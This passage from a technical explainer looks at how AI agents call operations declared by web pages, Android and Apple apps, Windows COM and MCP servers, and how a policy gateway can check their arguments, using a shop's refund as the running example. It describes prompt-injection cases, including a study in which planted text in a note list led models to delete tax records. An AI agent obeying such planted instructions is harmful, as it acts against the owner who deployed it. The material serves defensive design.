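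Other agents have been slower. In October, Journal du Net reported that ChatGPT and Codex were the only mainstream agents with native support, and that Claude and Gemini lacked it. Google had promised in May, in Chrome for Developers' *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (2026), that Gemini in Chrome would get it "soon". Chrome may also be behind schedule. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) scheduled the trial to end with version 156 and the feature to ship in 157, but on 26 November Google's documentation still labelled WebMCP an origin trial while describing features for versions 159 and 160. Microsoft Edge has also run a trial, with a listed expiry date of 17 November.

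Many pages now have tools, and at least one widely available agent can call them, but it isn't clear how much the tools are used. As of late August, neither OpenAI nor Shopify had published figures for tool calls or completed tasks.

### Safari, Firefox and the W3C review

The team behind WebKit, Safari's engine, formally opposed WebMCP in June. Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, quotes the team's reasons and agrees with them. If an agent struggles to use a site, the team considers this "a gap in the page's own semantics", which developers should close in HTML and in ARIA, markup that gives screen readers extra information. That would benefit everyone, whereas WebMCP gives agents a better description of the site than blind users get. Hidde, in *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, quotes the team's further objection that nothing guarantees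 a tool does what it declares.

The second objection is correct, and applies to MCP as well. The first is a good argument for better HTML, but somebody would have to extend HTML and ARIA with named actions and typed inputs to describe the refund behind a button. Idan Levin, whose company published a benchmark of WebMCP, argued in the W3C TAG discussion that this would mean rebuilding the same layer inside HTML. Levin considers that version less secure, because an agent would have to read more untrusted page content to find the actions. A gateway could work with either version if it receives the action's name and arguments before the action happens.

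The Technical Architecture Group hasn't reached a decision on WebMCP. In an interim comment on 26 October, it acknowledged that current agents can be slow and brittle on ordinary pages and that WebMCP addresses this. It also listed concerns it wants resolved before WebMCP ships, including that sites might end up with functions only agents can reach. It is waiting for an updated position from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla was officially neutral in August, although Farolino reported that it supported the JavaScript version in particular. In October, Google was changing the interface to win Mozilla's support. On 5 November, the unofficial *WebMCP* guide listed both Firefox's and Safari's positions as under discussion.

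Neither browser supports WebMCP yet. The community group offers a script that imitates `document.modelContext` in other browsers, but an agent there still has to know to look for the tools. A supplier that wants its operations to reach agents in any browser, or without one, also needs to run an MCP server.

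## Finding the operations that phone and desktop applications declare

The courier's phone app and the old accounting program on the office PC may have declared operations even though they aren't web pages and may not have MCP servers. Desktop systems have let one application call another since the 1990s, Android has done so since its first release, and both are now adding interfaces for AI agents. Most of these calls pass through the operating system, but its use as a policy gateway is limited because operating systems mostly check which application is calling which and check the arguments very little.

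### Android intents

An Android app asks another app to do something by sending an intent, a structured request that Android delivers. Suppose an agent on the owner's phone wants to text the customer about the refund. The intent might look like this, with Android's longer names shortened:

```
action   SENDTO
data     smsto:CUSTOMER_NUMBER
extra    sms_body = "We have refunded 40 euros for order 1042."
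```

The action is the general type of task to perform. The data is the address of the item the task involves, here a phone number. Extras are any other named values.

An explicit intent names the component that should receive it. The one above is implicit, so Android has to find a receiver. Each app's manifest, a file that describes the app to the system, can contain intent filters for the requests the app accepts. Android compares the intent's action, data and category (an optional label) with these filters and ignores the extras. If several apps have a matching screen, Android normally asks the user to choose one, unless the user has set a default. Broadcasts, intents meant for many receivers, go to every match.

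A gateway could use an intent's action to decide whether to allow it. For example, a rule could allow DIAL, which opens the phone app with a number filled in, but refuse CALL, which places the call and requires a permission. The extras are less helpful, because Android has no schema that lists which extras a receiver expects or what types they should have. Many common intents also prepare an operation without completing it. SENDTO usually opens a message with the text filled in and leaves the user to press "Send", so an agent working overnight would need another way to press it.

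### When the wrong application sends or receives an intent

Chin, Felt and colleagues (2011), in *Analyzing Inter-Application Communication in Android*, studied what happens when intents reach the wrong app. They built a tool that looks for risky uses of intents in an app's code and used it to examine 20 apps. They found 34 exploitable vulnerabilities in 12 of them.

In some of these problems, an intent reached the wrong app. If the shop's app used an implicit intent to pass a customer's address to its own label printer, a malicious app with a matching filter could receive the address instead, and could also return a false result. In others, a malicious app sent an intent to a component that the developer had meant only for internal use. Developers could easily expose such a component by accident, because at that time adding an intent filter opened it to other apps by default.

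Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011) described a related problem in *Permission Re-Delegation*. Android's Settings app had a component that switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and GPS on or off when it received a message from the app's own buttons. The component didn't check where the message came from, so an app without permission to change those settings could change them by sending it a message.

Google has since closed some of these gaps. Android 5 stopped apps from connecting to background services through implicit intents, and Android 12 made developers state whether a component with an intent filter is open to other apps. Developers can also require other apps to hold a permission. According to *System Permissions*, an old guide for Android developers, Android can enforce a permission when an app starts another app's screen, connects to a service, or sends or receives a broadcast.

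The same mistakes can happen with any declared operation. An operation's name doesn't identify the program that will carry it out, so if an agent can reach two servers that both offer `refund_order`, the gateway's rule has to specify the server as well. The receiving program also has to check who is calling. Even that check isn't enough when a legitimate caller is acting for somebody else, as Settings was and as an agent is when it follows planted instructions.

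### AppFunctions

AppFunctions is Android's newer interface, designed with agents in mind. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, it lets an app behave like an MCP server on the phone. If the shop had its own Android app, the developer could declare the refund operation like this:

```
/**
 * Refund some or all of a paid order to the customer.
 *
 * @param orderId The number of the order.
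 * @param amount The amount to refund.
 * @param currency The currency code, such as "EUR".
 */
@AppFunction(isDescribedByKDoc = true)
suspend fun refundOrder(
    orderId: Int,
    amount: Double,
    currency: String,
): Refund = sendRefund(orderId, amount, currency)
```

This is an ordinary function in Kotlin, the usual language for Android apps, with a marker above it. The comment becomes the description that the agent reads. When the developer builds the app, Google's library generates a file that lists every declared function, and Android indexes the functions from that file.

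The developer utzcoz, who studied Android's source code after Google presented AppFunctions in February 2026, reports that Android's index of app functions lists each function's identifier, the name of its app, the types of its inputs and result, and whether it is on by default. A second record holds any later change the app makes to that setting. An agent can search the index without opening the app. A developer can also list the registered functions from a computer connected to the phone to review them before an agent gets access.

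How much a gateway can check depends on how the developer defines a function's arguments. In one of Google's examples, `createCalendarEvent` takes a title and a start time, so a rule could refuse events outside office hours. In another, `createPlaylistFromQuery` takes a single piece of text, such as "top jazz albums from 2026". Accepting free text does little harm in a music app, but a refund function that took one sentence would be almost as hard to check as a click.

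The function runs on the phone and can use the app's existing state, so the developer doesn't need to maintain a separate server. As with WebMCP, this makes a network gateway less useful.

### Who may call an AppFunction

A caller needs a permission named `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS`. The e Foundation, which offers its own version of Android, keeps a copy of Android's source code. According to a comment in that copy, only "privileged system apps", which come with the phone's software, currently receive this permission. So the owner can't install an agent of their choice and have it call the courier's functions.

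According to utzcoz, Android makes several more checks before passing on each call. It confirms the calling app's identity, then applies any policy a company has set for its phones. It also checks that the agent has access to the app and that the function is switched on. A list of approved agents identifies each one by its name and signing certificate, which makes it hard for another app to pose as Gemini, Google's assistant.

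This design deals with much of what went wrong with intents. The request names the receiving app, so Android doesn't have to infer it. That app also gets the caller's name and signature, which WebMCP has no settled way to provide.

In the code that utzcoz describes, Android records access separately for each pair of agent and app. The user can grant or deny access, and that choice overrides decisions by others, such as an administrator. But the system can also grant access in advance, which stands unless someone denies it, so an agent may have access that the user never approved. A switch in Android's code turns this whole part of the system on or off, and its setting may differ between phones.

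None of these checks covers the values of the arguments. If the agent had access to the app, Android would pass on a request to refund 4,000 euros just as it would one for 40. Its log of calls wouldn't help much afterwards either, because the columns that utzcoz lists include the agent, the target app, the time and whether the call came from a user's request or a schedule, but not the function or its arguments. The owner could see that Gemini had used the shop's app at 14:05, but not whether it had looked up an order or refunded one. Android deletes these entries after seven days.

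Prompt injection makes the missing check more serious. In one of Google's examples, an agent finds a noodle recipe in an email from Lisa and adds the ingredients to a shopping list, using a search function in the email app and then another function in the shopping app. If the email contained planted instructions and the agent obeyed them, the call would still pass Android's checks, because a genuine, approved agent would be calling a function it was allowed to call. Only a check on the arguments, or on where they came from, could catch this.

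### What Gemini can call today

Google's descriptions of AppFunctions from February and May seem to conflict. In February, Google announced that Gemini on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones could fetch photos from Samsung Gallery in response to requests such as "Show me pictures of my cat". Gemini could already use AppFunctions in calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several manufacturers. Yet as of May, the *Overview of AppFunctions* describes the Gemini integration as a private preview with trusted testers. Also in May, Google's *Top AI on Android updates for building intelligent experiences* (2026) called the interface an experimental preview.

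Gemini could call functions in a selected group of apps for people with supported phones. Other developers could write functions and test them on a phone, but couldn't make them available to Gemini's users. Google confirmed in its answers to developers that only a limited number of apps and agents had access to the whole system.

Google began to widen access on 28 October, when *Build and manage Connected Apps in one place* (Mistry and Lowe, 2026) announced a platform for connecting apps to Gemini and Google Search. Developers can connect an app through AppFunctions or an MCP server in the cloud, according to Google's text as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Developers Can Now Build Apps For Google Search* (2026). They then register the app, test it and submit it for review. *Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search* (Rao, 2026) reports that the preview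 is open only to developers in the US, who join a waitlist and get access in phases. Google gave no date for general availability, according to AndroidGuys' *Google Android Dev Summit Unveils New Tools for AI Agents* (2026).

On 4 November Google published a release candidate of the AppFunctions library, normally the last stage before a stable version. So developers can reasonably start building now, but Google still decides which apps Gemini can call.

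It's hard to say how many apps have useful functions. Rao gives Google's figure of more than 50 connected apps across Gemini and Search, but this isn't a count of apps with AppFunctions, because apps can also connect through cloud servers. Google's *AEP guideline* for app developers covers 11 types of app, from messaging to tools that lock doors. Its examples for shopping apps include searching the catalogue, managing the cart and supporting purchases. But an app needs to implement only one relevant use, and integration is optional for now. The courier's app could meet the guideline by letting an agent track parcels, even if it had no function for booking one.

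Google noted in May that Gemini can already operate the screen in some apps that lack suitable functions. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* says that developers control what they offer through AppFunctions or MCP, but that the phone's built-in assistant is in control when it uses the screen.

### Apple's App Intents

Apple's equivalent for iPhones, iPads and Macs is App Intents, which it introduced in 2022. Despite the name, an App Intent is closer to an AppFunction than to an Android intent. The developer declares an action with a title, typed parameters and the code that carries it out. Apple's development tools extract a description of the action when they build the app, so the system can find the action without running the app.

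The types can be quite precise. A parameter can be a number within a set range, a date, a choice from a fixed list, or one of the app's own objects, such as an order. Apple also provides a type for an amount of money, which keeps the number and the currency together. A refund action that takes an order and an amount of money would give a gateway nearly everything it needs to apply the shop's policy.

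A gateway is difficult to place between an agent and an app's App Intents because Apple's own software makes the calls, mainly through Siri, the Spotlight search tool and Shortcuts, an app in which users assemble actions into small programs. Apple offers no general interface that lets another company's agent call any app's App Intents. On a Mac, the owner could build a shortcut that performs the refund and let a gateway run it by name from the command line. The gateway would check the order and amount before passing them to the shortcut.

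App Intents can prompt the user to confirm before they act, but the developer normally writes that step into the action's own code. A careless developer can therefore leave it out, as with the first WebMCP design.

In 2024 Apple added schemas, which are fixed definitions of common actions, so that Siri could match a spoken request to an app's action without a set phrase. The first schemas covered areas such as mail, photos and word processing, but not shopping or payments, so a refund action had no obvious schema to follow. Apple postponed the more capable Siri in March 2025. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini and would support a more personalised Siri that year. A stronger model should help Siri choose the right action, but it doesn't add a refund action to an app that lacks one.

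### Apple events and AppleScript

Since 1991, Mac applications have also been able to control one another by sending Apple events, messages that contain a command and its parameters. Most people who use them write in AppleScript, a language that resembles English. An application that supports scripting comes with a dictionary, which lists its commands, its objects and the types of their properties. Anyone can read the dictionary in Apple's Script Editor.

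Even with a good dictionary, a single event may not contain enough information to apply a policy. A script that emails the customer through Apple's Mail creates a message, adds a recipient and then sends the message. The last event contains the command `send` and a reference to the message, but not the customer's address or the text, so a gateway would have to keep track of the earlier events, as it would for an MCP tool that takes only a handle.

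Since Mojave, released in 2018, macOS has asked the user for permission the first time one application tries to control another. It saves the answer for that pair of applications, and the user can change it later in the privacy settings. This stops a newly installed program from controlling Mail without the user's knowledge.

But the permission is broad, so an application allowed to control Mail can normally read and delete messages as well as send them. Apple can limit a sandboxed application, which runs with restricted access to the rest of the system, to a group of commands, such as those for composing mail. Permission to control Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, is the most dangerous kind. Terminal's dictionary has a command that runs the text it is given, so an agent with this permission can do almost anything the user can.

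### COM automation on Windows

The old accounting program probably runs on Windows, where the equivalent system is COM (Component Object Model). An application can use COM to offer objects with named methods and properties, as Excel does with workbooks, sheets and cells. A type library describes the methods and the types of their arguments. A script can also look up a method by name while it runs and pass values labeled with their types, but then a mistake may not show up until the call.

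Many Windows business programs from the 1990s and 2000s have COM interfaces, so it's worth checking for one before having an agent control the mouse. But the interface may cover only part of the program, and it can disappear in a later version. For example, Microsoft's new Outlook for Windows doesn't support the COM automation that the classic version has.

COM's weakness is that Windows normally lets any program running under a user's account control that user's other applications without asking permission. The ILOVEYOU worm exploited this in May 2000. When someone opened the email attachment, a script used Outlook's automation interface to send itself to everyone in the address book. Outlook's operations worked as declared, but nothing checked whether the script should be using them.

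Microsoft responded by making Outlook ask the user before another program reads addresses or sends mail. Later versions normally skip this prompt if the computer has up-to-date antivirus software. That spares people many prompts about harmless programs, but the antivirus check doesn't help when an email misleads an agent that the owner installed on purpose.

### Windows interfaces for agents

In May 2025 Microsoft announced two newer ways for Windows applications to offer operations. One of them, App Actions, lets an application declare small tasks, such as editing a photo, for Windows and other applications to suggest. The developer lists each action's inputs and outputs in a file, and Windows registers the action when the user installs the application.

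The inputs have types, but the early types were broad, such as text, photos, documents, files and contacts. They suit a menu that appears when someone selects a picture. A refund's order number and amount would probably have to be passed as text, so a gateway would need extra information about the format.

MCP on Windows looks more useful for the shop. Windows keeps a registry where agents can find the MCP servers on the computer. Microsoft released it as a public preview in November 2025, with servers for files and Windows settings among those included. An accounting company could add its own server, which would give the agent the same kind of tool list as a server on the web.

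Microsoft's security plan from May 2025 is close to Anderson's reference monitor. Windows would route all traffic between agents and these servers through a trusted proxy, which could apply policies, obtain the user's consent and keep a record. Users would approve each tool separately for each agent. Microsoft also planned to require servers to have a digital signature and keep their tool definitions unchanged while running.

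A proxy in that position receives the arguments as well as the tool's name, so it could enforce the 50-euro limit. But the controls Microsoft described concern which agent may use which tool. Approving the refund tool for the agent would allow refunds of any size, unless the owner could add a rule about the amount.

### Where the owner can check the arguments

The table compares these systems from an outside agent's point of view. In all of them, the application's developer decides which operations to declare, though sometimes from a list that the platform provides.

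| System | Who declares | Precision of types | Who may call | Is the user asked? | Can an outside check read the arguments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android intents | The app's developer; Android defines common actions | Low; extras have no shared schema | Other apps, if the component is open to them | Sometimes, to choose an app | Android carries them, but has no place for the owner's rules |
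| AppFunctions | The app's developer | As precise as the function's inputs | Approved agents with a system permission | Perhaps once per agent and app; advance grants are possible | They pass through Android, but its checks ignore their values |
| App Intents | The app's developer; Apple defines some schemas | High | Siri, Spotlight and Shortcuts | If the action's code asks | Only before a gateway runs a shortcut |
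| Apple events | The application's developer | Medium; arguments may refer to earlier objects | Applications with permission | Once per pair of applications | Only in a gateway that sends the events itself |
| COM | The application's developer | Medium to high, with a type library | Normally any program under the user's account | Rarely | Only in a gateway that makes the calls itself |
| App Actions | The application's developer | Low for numbers and money | Windows and other applications | The user usually picks the action | Only before the call, in the calling program |
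| MCP on Windows | The server's developer | As precise as the input schema | Agents that the user approves | Once per agent and tool, in Microsoft's plan | Yes, in the proxy |

For the older desktop systems, the owner can add the missing check by writing a small MCP server that makes the COM calls or sends the Apple events. The agent would call `record_refund` on this server, and the gateway would check the order number and amount before the server did anything to the accounting program.

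This works only if the agent can't call the accounting program directly. On a Mac, the owner can permit the server, but not the agent, to control the program. The two need to run separately, because macOS treats a script started from Terminal as part of Terminal, so an agent working there could inherit the permission. Windows doesn't separate programs this way under a single account, so the agent should have its own account or, better, a different computer.

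The owner has fewer options on a phone. Google and Apple decide which agents can call an app's functions, and neither lets the owner add a rule about amounts. The shop's own app could enforce the 50-euro limit inside its refund function. For the courier's app, the owner depends on whatever limits the courier built in, and would do better to ask whether the courier has an MCP server.

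## Defining an operation that a policy can check

Whoever writes `refund_order`, whether the shop's owner or a software company, decides what it accepts, does and returns, and therefore what a gateway can check later. An operation can have a clear name and a complete schema but still lack the number that the policy limits.

### Web verbs

Jiang and colleagues, whose position paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, want websites to publish "web verbs". A web verb is a typed function for one operation on a site, such as getting directions or adding a product to a cart. Its code may call the site's API or run a browser script (a method covered later), but the agent calls it the same way. Jiang and colleagues set five requirements:

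- A description in ordinary language makes the intended operation clear.
- Every input has a name and a type.
- The result is a record with named fields, so that later steps don't have to extract values from text.
- An agent can combine verbs in a short program with loops and conditions.
- Each call exposes its inputs and outputs for logging and checking.

This is enough for an agent to use a verb, but a policy needs more. Jiang and colleagues also want a future standard to cover preconditions, postconditions and permission manifests, though they leave the details open. For a refund, the preconditions might be that the customer has paid for the order and that the refund is no larger than the amount still refundable. The postcondition might be that the order's refunded total has risen by exactly the amount of the refund. A manifest might allow the code to read orders and create refunds but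 not to send email.

They also propose full names such as `amazon.com::addToCart`, in which each site controls the names under its own domain. MCP's naming rules are weaker. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool's name should be unique within its server, but two servers may give themselves the same name. A gateway should therefore identify each server by a label that the gateway itself assigns.

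### Ranking hotels in Anchorage

One of Jiang and colleagues' case studies shows how an agent can lose track of a task while clicking. A user who is spending three days in Anchorage and wants to visit two museums a day asks for hotels ranked by their total distance to all the museums. The agent entered the museums as stops on a single route and used the length of that route as the total. None of its clicks failed, and the answer looked plausible.

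The two measures can rank hotels differently. Suppose three museums stand along a straight road, at 0, 5 and 10 kilometres. A hotel beside the middle museum has a total distance of 10 kilometres, and a hotel beside the museum at 0 has a total of 15, so the middle hotel should come first. But a single route past all three museums is 15 kilometres long from the middle hotel and 10 from the other, which reverses the ranking.

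With web verbs, the agent wrote a short program that called `get_direction` once for each pair of hotel and museum and added up the distances for each hotel. Anyone can read the program to confirm that it computes the right total, which is much harder with a long record of clicks. But a gateway wouldn't have caught the mistake, because looking up a route is harmless, and an agent with verbs could also have written the wrong loop.

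Jiang and colleagues picked this case and one about buying furniture from an evaluation of their own prototype. They had written verbs for more than ten websites, and the prototype completed all of the more than one hundred tasks they tried. Because the developers chose the two cases themselves, the cases show that clicking agents can make this kind of mistake, but not how often they do.

The published code for `get_direction` is also more loosely typed than readers might expect from the argument for typed actions. It takes both places as free text and returns the distance as text, with "N/A" as the default, so the agent's program has to convert the distance to a number. Text values may be good enough for ranking hotels, but a refund needs stricter types.

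### refund_order in full

A stricter definition for the shop's MCP server might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund part or all of one paid order to the original payment method. Takes effect at once and cannot be cancelled.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id":     { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1,
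                        "maximum": 20000,
                        "x-mcp-header": "Amount-Cents" },
      "currency":     { "type": "string", "enum": ["EUR"] },
      "request_id":   { "type": "string", "minLength": 8 }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "currency", "request_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
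      "refund_id":    { "type": "string" },
      "order_id":     { "type": "integer" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer" },
      "currency":     { "type": "string" },
      "status":       { "type": "string", "enum": ["paid", "pending"] }
    },
    "required": ["refund_id", "order_id", "amount_cents",
                 "currency", "status"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true,
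    "idempotentHint": true, "openWorldHint": true
  },
  "_meta": {
    "shop.example/effect": "money_out",
    "shop.example/can_undo": false
  }
}
```

The operation identifies the order by number because "Anna Schmidt's order" could match two customers, and the gateway couldn't determine which one the server would choose. If the agent has only a name, it can first call a read-only `find_order` to get the number. Knowing the number shouldn't be enough to get a refund, so the server still has to check on every call that the caller is allowed to refund that order.

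The amount is a whole number of cents, which avoids the rounding errors that decimal fractions can cause. The `x-mcp-header` line tells the client to copy the amount into a header, which MCP permits for integers but not for decimal numbers. The gateway can then enforce the 50-euro limit without reading the body of the request, as long as the server rejects any request in which the amounts in the header and the body differ.

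Real refund operations don't always include the amount. In Shopify's *Create a refund for an item in an order*, the first example specifies an order, an item and a quantity. Shopify works out how to apply the refund, and the total appears only in the response. Everything in the call has a type, but a gateway that sees only the call can't enforce a 50-euro limit.

The schema's maximum of 200 euros applies to every caller. This agent's lower maximum belongs in the gateway's policy, since the owner may want to let a manager refund more. A schema can't express a limit that depends on the order, such as the amount left to refund, so the server has to check that.

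`refund_order` has no argument for where the money goes. The money always goes back to the original payment method, so planted instructions can't redirect it to someone else's account. The `additionalProperties` line makes the schema reject any field that isn't listed. Without it, a later version of the server might accept an optional field that the owner's rules don't cover. For example, Shopify's refund operation has an optional field that turns a refund into store credit.

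MCP's standard hints describe an operation's effect poorly. A blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a destructive change as the opposite of an additive one. A refund adds a record and sends money away, so a developer could reasonably mark it as either. No hint covers whether anyone can undo the action. The definition above puts the effect and whether it can be undone in `_meta`, a field for an organization's own labels. This works for the shop because the owner controls both the server and the gateway, but off-the-shelf clients will ignore labels they don't recognize.

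The result repeats the order and amount so that the agent, or someone reading the log, can compare them with the request. A separate `get_refund` operation would let the agent check again later. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) tested such read operations on 368 tasks in eight desktop applications. When agents were told not to use commands that read back the state of the work, the success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3%.

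### Protection against running twice

Suppose the agent calls `refund_order` and the connection drops before the result arrives. The agent doesn't know whether the refund went through. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes what can go wrong if the agent acts without finding out. If it repeats the call, it may pay the customer twice. If it assumes the call succeeded, the customer may get nothing. If it tries to reverse the payment, it may reverse one that never happened.

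The `request_id` argument is an idempotency key, which lets the server recognize a repeated request. If the server has already handled a request with that key, it returns the original result and sends no more money. This makes `refund_order` safe to repeat, unlike the earlier version, and tells the agent what happened the first time. Trofimov and Novikov point out that MCP's `idempotentHint` can declare that a call is safe to repeat but doesn't supply a key.

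Shopify has required idempotency keys for refunds since version 2026-04 of its interface. Its *Making idempotency mandatory for inventory adjustments and refund mutations* (2025) explains that duplicate refunds had caused financial losses. Shopify also rejects a key reused with different arguments. However, the schema doesn't mark the key as required, so a developer or agent that relies on the schema discovers the requirement only when a call fails. Shopify's example of a store-credit refund for version 2026-04 omits the key.

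The language model shouldn't choose the key, because it may generate a new one for each attempt, and the server would treat each one as a new refund. The gateway could instead build the key from the support ticket's number. The shop would then pay at most one refund per ticket, even if the agent tried again with a different amount.

### Too large, too small or too vague

Here are three other ways the owner could have let the agent make the same refund:

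```
resolve_case(ticket_id=5531)

set_refund_order(1042)
set_refund_amount(40)
set_refund_currency("EUR")
submit_refund()

run_script(code="...")
```

| Version | What the gateway can read | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| `resolve_case` | The ticket | Whether there will be a refund, its size, and any other effects, such as an email or a replacement parcel |
| One operation per form field | One value at a time | The whole refund, at the moment when the money moves |
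| `run_script` | Some code | What the code will do |

`resolve_case` is too large because the server decides what to do about the damaged parcel, so the gateway can only allow or refuse the whole operation. Jiang and colleagues raise a similar objection from the agent's side. An agent can't compare products before buying if a shopping site offers one verb for the entire purchase, but it can if searching, adding to the cart and checking out are separate verbs.

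Defining one operation per field makes the operations too small. This reproduces the form with better names, and `submit_refund` is as uninformative as a "Confirm" button. Jiang and colleagues warn that very small operations bring back the long sequences of steps they were meant to replace.

They leave the right size for an operation to future guidelines. For a policy, a sensible rule is to have one operation for each effect the owner might want to allow or refuse separately. Refunding a customer, emailing them and sending a replacement would then be three operations. Steps that nobody would want to approve separately can be combined into one. Wu and colleagues combined five steps for laying out a printed map into one command, and ten such commands raised overall success from 72.3% to 74.5%.

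Another way to merge tools is to put many operations behind one name, as in `admin(action="refund", ...)`. The gateway can still read the action, but rules based on the tool's name no longer work, and the same hints have to cover refunds and order lookups. Merging tools this way also makes agents less reliable. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks and underlying actions but changed how the tools presented them. Merging all of a domain's tools into one cut success by a median of 19 percentage points across nine open models, while splitting tools up mostly did little harm.

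The argument to `run_script` has a type, but the type is text, which can contain any program, so it doesn't restrict what the script does. An instruction in ordinary language, such as "refund the customer for the damaged item", has the same problem. The `execute_sql` example in MCP's documentation takes a region and a database query. A gateway can easily check the region, but the query might look up one order or delete them all. The owner could replace `execute_sql` with a few operations that contain fixed queries and accept only values such as an order number.

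Even a parameter that accepts only web addresses can be too broad. The Markdownify server's tool for converting web pages to plain text accepted almost any address, so an attacker could get an agent to request pages from the server's private network. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu et al., 2026) collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in MCP servers, including this one. In 81% of them, untrusted input could reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query or a system command.

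Some arguments have to be free text, such as the body of an email to the customer. The definition can at least keep the recipient in a separate typed field, so the gateway can check who will get the message even if it can't fully evaluate the contents.

### Prepare and commit

Sometimes nobody knows the amount until the server calculates it, as in Shopify's example. The owner can then split the refund into two operations. The first calculates the refund and saves a draft, and the second pays it:

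```
prepare_refund(order_id=1042, line_item=3, quantity=1)
  result: draft_id="d_77", amount_cents=4000, currency="EUR",
          expires_in_minutes=15

commit_refund(draft_id="d_77", order_id=1042,
              amount_cents=4000, currency="EUR")
```

`commit_refund` repeats the order and amount, which solves the earlier problem of a call that contains only a handle. The gateway checks these values, and the server rejects the payment if they differ from the draft. If the server pays each draft only once, the draft's identifier also works as the idempotency key.

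Preparing first also helps when several actions share a limit. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Both bookings succeed, for a total of 1,600 euros, and the flight is non-refundable. If the agent had first asked for prices, or placed holds that would expire, a policy could have checked the total before the agent spent any money.

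Splitting an operation doesn't stop a misled agent, because the agent can call both halves. Many developers use an even weaker safeguard, a `confirm=true` flag that the model itself can set. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, tested one on a server that stored notes. The user asked an agent to delete an old draft, but the list of notes contained a planted instruction to also delete "tax records 2025". Even when the planted text didn't mention the flag, the models set it and deleted the records in 127 of 169 attempts. All five models were cheap ones, and one never attempted the deletion.

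The decision to commit therefore has to come from outside the model. The owner could give the agent only `prepare_refund` and let the gateway call `commit_refund` after checking the draft. The gateway could then commit small refunds overnight and hold larger ones for a person to review.

An MCP server can also ask the user a question through the host, but not every host supports this. The server should refuse to act if it can't get an answer. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that asked by default before a destructive action, but 130 of them could still run when the host couldn't pass on the question. Of these, 100 accepted a flag from the model instead, and 30 ran without asking. The server also can't rely on the host to have asked already, since 32 of the 41 open-source hosts and agent development kits in the study had no approval step by default.

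The extra call isn't worth making for every operation. When the agent already has the amount, as it does for the damaged parcel, the gateway can check everything it needs to in a single call to `refund_order`.

### How well agents handle stricter definitions

A precise definition is useful only if agents can follow it. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) reports a controlled test of whether formal schemas reduce mistakes. The same information about the same tools was presented in three forms: ordinary prose, a schema, and a schema with detailed error messages. The agent had to diagnose software faults from logs, settings and code within 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps.

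| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the tool's rules | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Valid calls that didn't suit the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Schemas reduced invalid calls by about a third, but unsuitable calls more than tripled. Part of that increase arose because only valid calls can count as unsuitable. The three kinds of failure totaled 6.86 per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas. Runs were limited to about seven steps on average, so nearly every step failed in both cases.

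The study tested only one model on eight tasks. The model had half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and solved none of the tasks, so the study doesn't show whether schemas help a capable agent finish its work. It does illustrate that schemas miss values that are valid but incorrect. A schema rejects "forty" as an amount but accepts order 1024 when the correct order is 1042, so the gateway still needs to check the order number against the ticket.

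The much larger study by Liu and colleagues suggests that how an operation is defined can matter a great deal. They tested eleven models on 2,748 tasks. One variant of the tools made the agent open a transaction, write the arguments one call at a time and then commit. The small model Qwen3-4B succeeded on 77% of tasks with the original tools but only 28% with this variant. Most other models from earlier generations also did badly with it, but the newest open models coped. Having to look up an identifier first, as with `find_order`, did not change Qwen3-4B's score.

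The transaction variant is more like one operation per form field than like `prepare_refund` and `commit_refund`, so a two-call refund would probably cause less trouble. The owner can test this with about 100 tasks from the agent's actual work, which Liu and colleagues found were enough to rank alternative definitions nearly as well as the full set did.

### What developers declare in practice

Most tools that the owner didn't write will have much less detailed definitions. Shi and colleagues examined 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers, chosen from popular GitHub projects. Every tool had a name, a description and an input schema. Only 325 used annotations, the field for hints about effects, and 234 described the structure of their results. About 65% of the descriptions gave only the tool's basic function, and 7% included security guidance, such as a restriction on use.

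Annotations are more common in other samples. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), 41% of 2,766 tools had them. Developers seem to decide whether to annotate server by server, since 72 servers had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. No tool had a seriously malformed schema, so the usual problem is missing information.

Trofimov and Novikov counted 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official registry and found at least one hint on 74% of them. But a single publisher supplied 45% of all the tools, each with the same four fields filled in. Without that publisher, the share with a hint falls to 53%. A filled-in field may also be uninformative. For instance, many tools marked as read-only also set the destructive hint, which is meaningless for a read-only tool. Only 3.1% of all the tools were marked as destructive.

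Confirmation steps are even rarer. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the registry have no confirmation step on the server, and that 70% have neither a confirmation step nor a destructive hint. MCP's defaults partly make up for this, because a client should assume that a tool without hints may be destructive. But a gateway that follows this rule will hold many harmless calls, so the owner will probably have to classify each outside tool by hand before the agent uses it.

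## Enforcing a policy over typed calls

Once the owner has decided which tools the agent may use, every call can go through the policy gateway. For the refund on the damaged parcel, the gateway would work like this:

1. It parses the request, checks that the header and body agree, and gets the server, the tool and the arguments: order 1042, 4,000 cents, EUR.
2. It checks the arguments against the schema that the owner reviewed.
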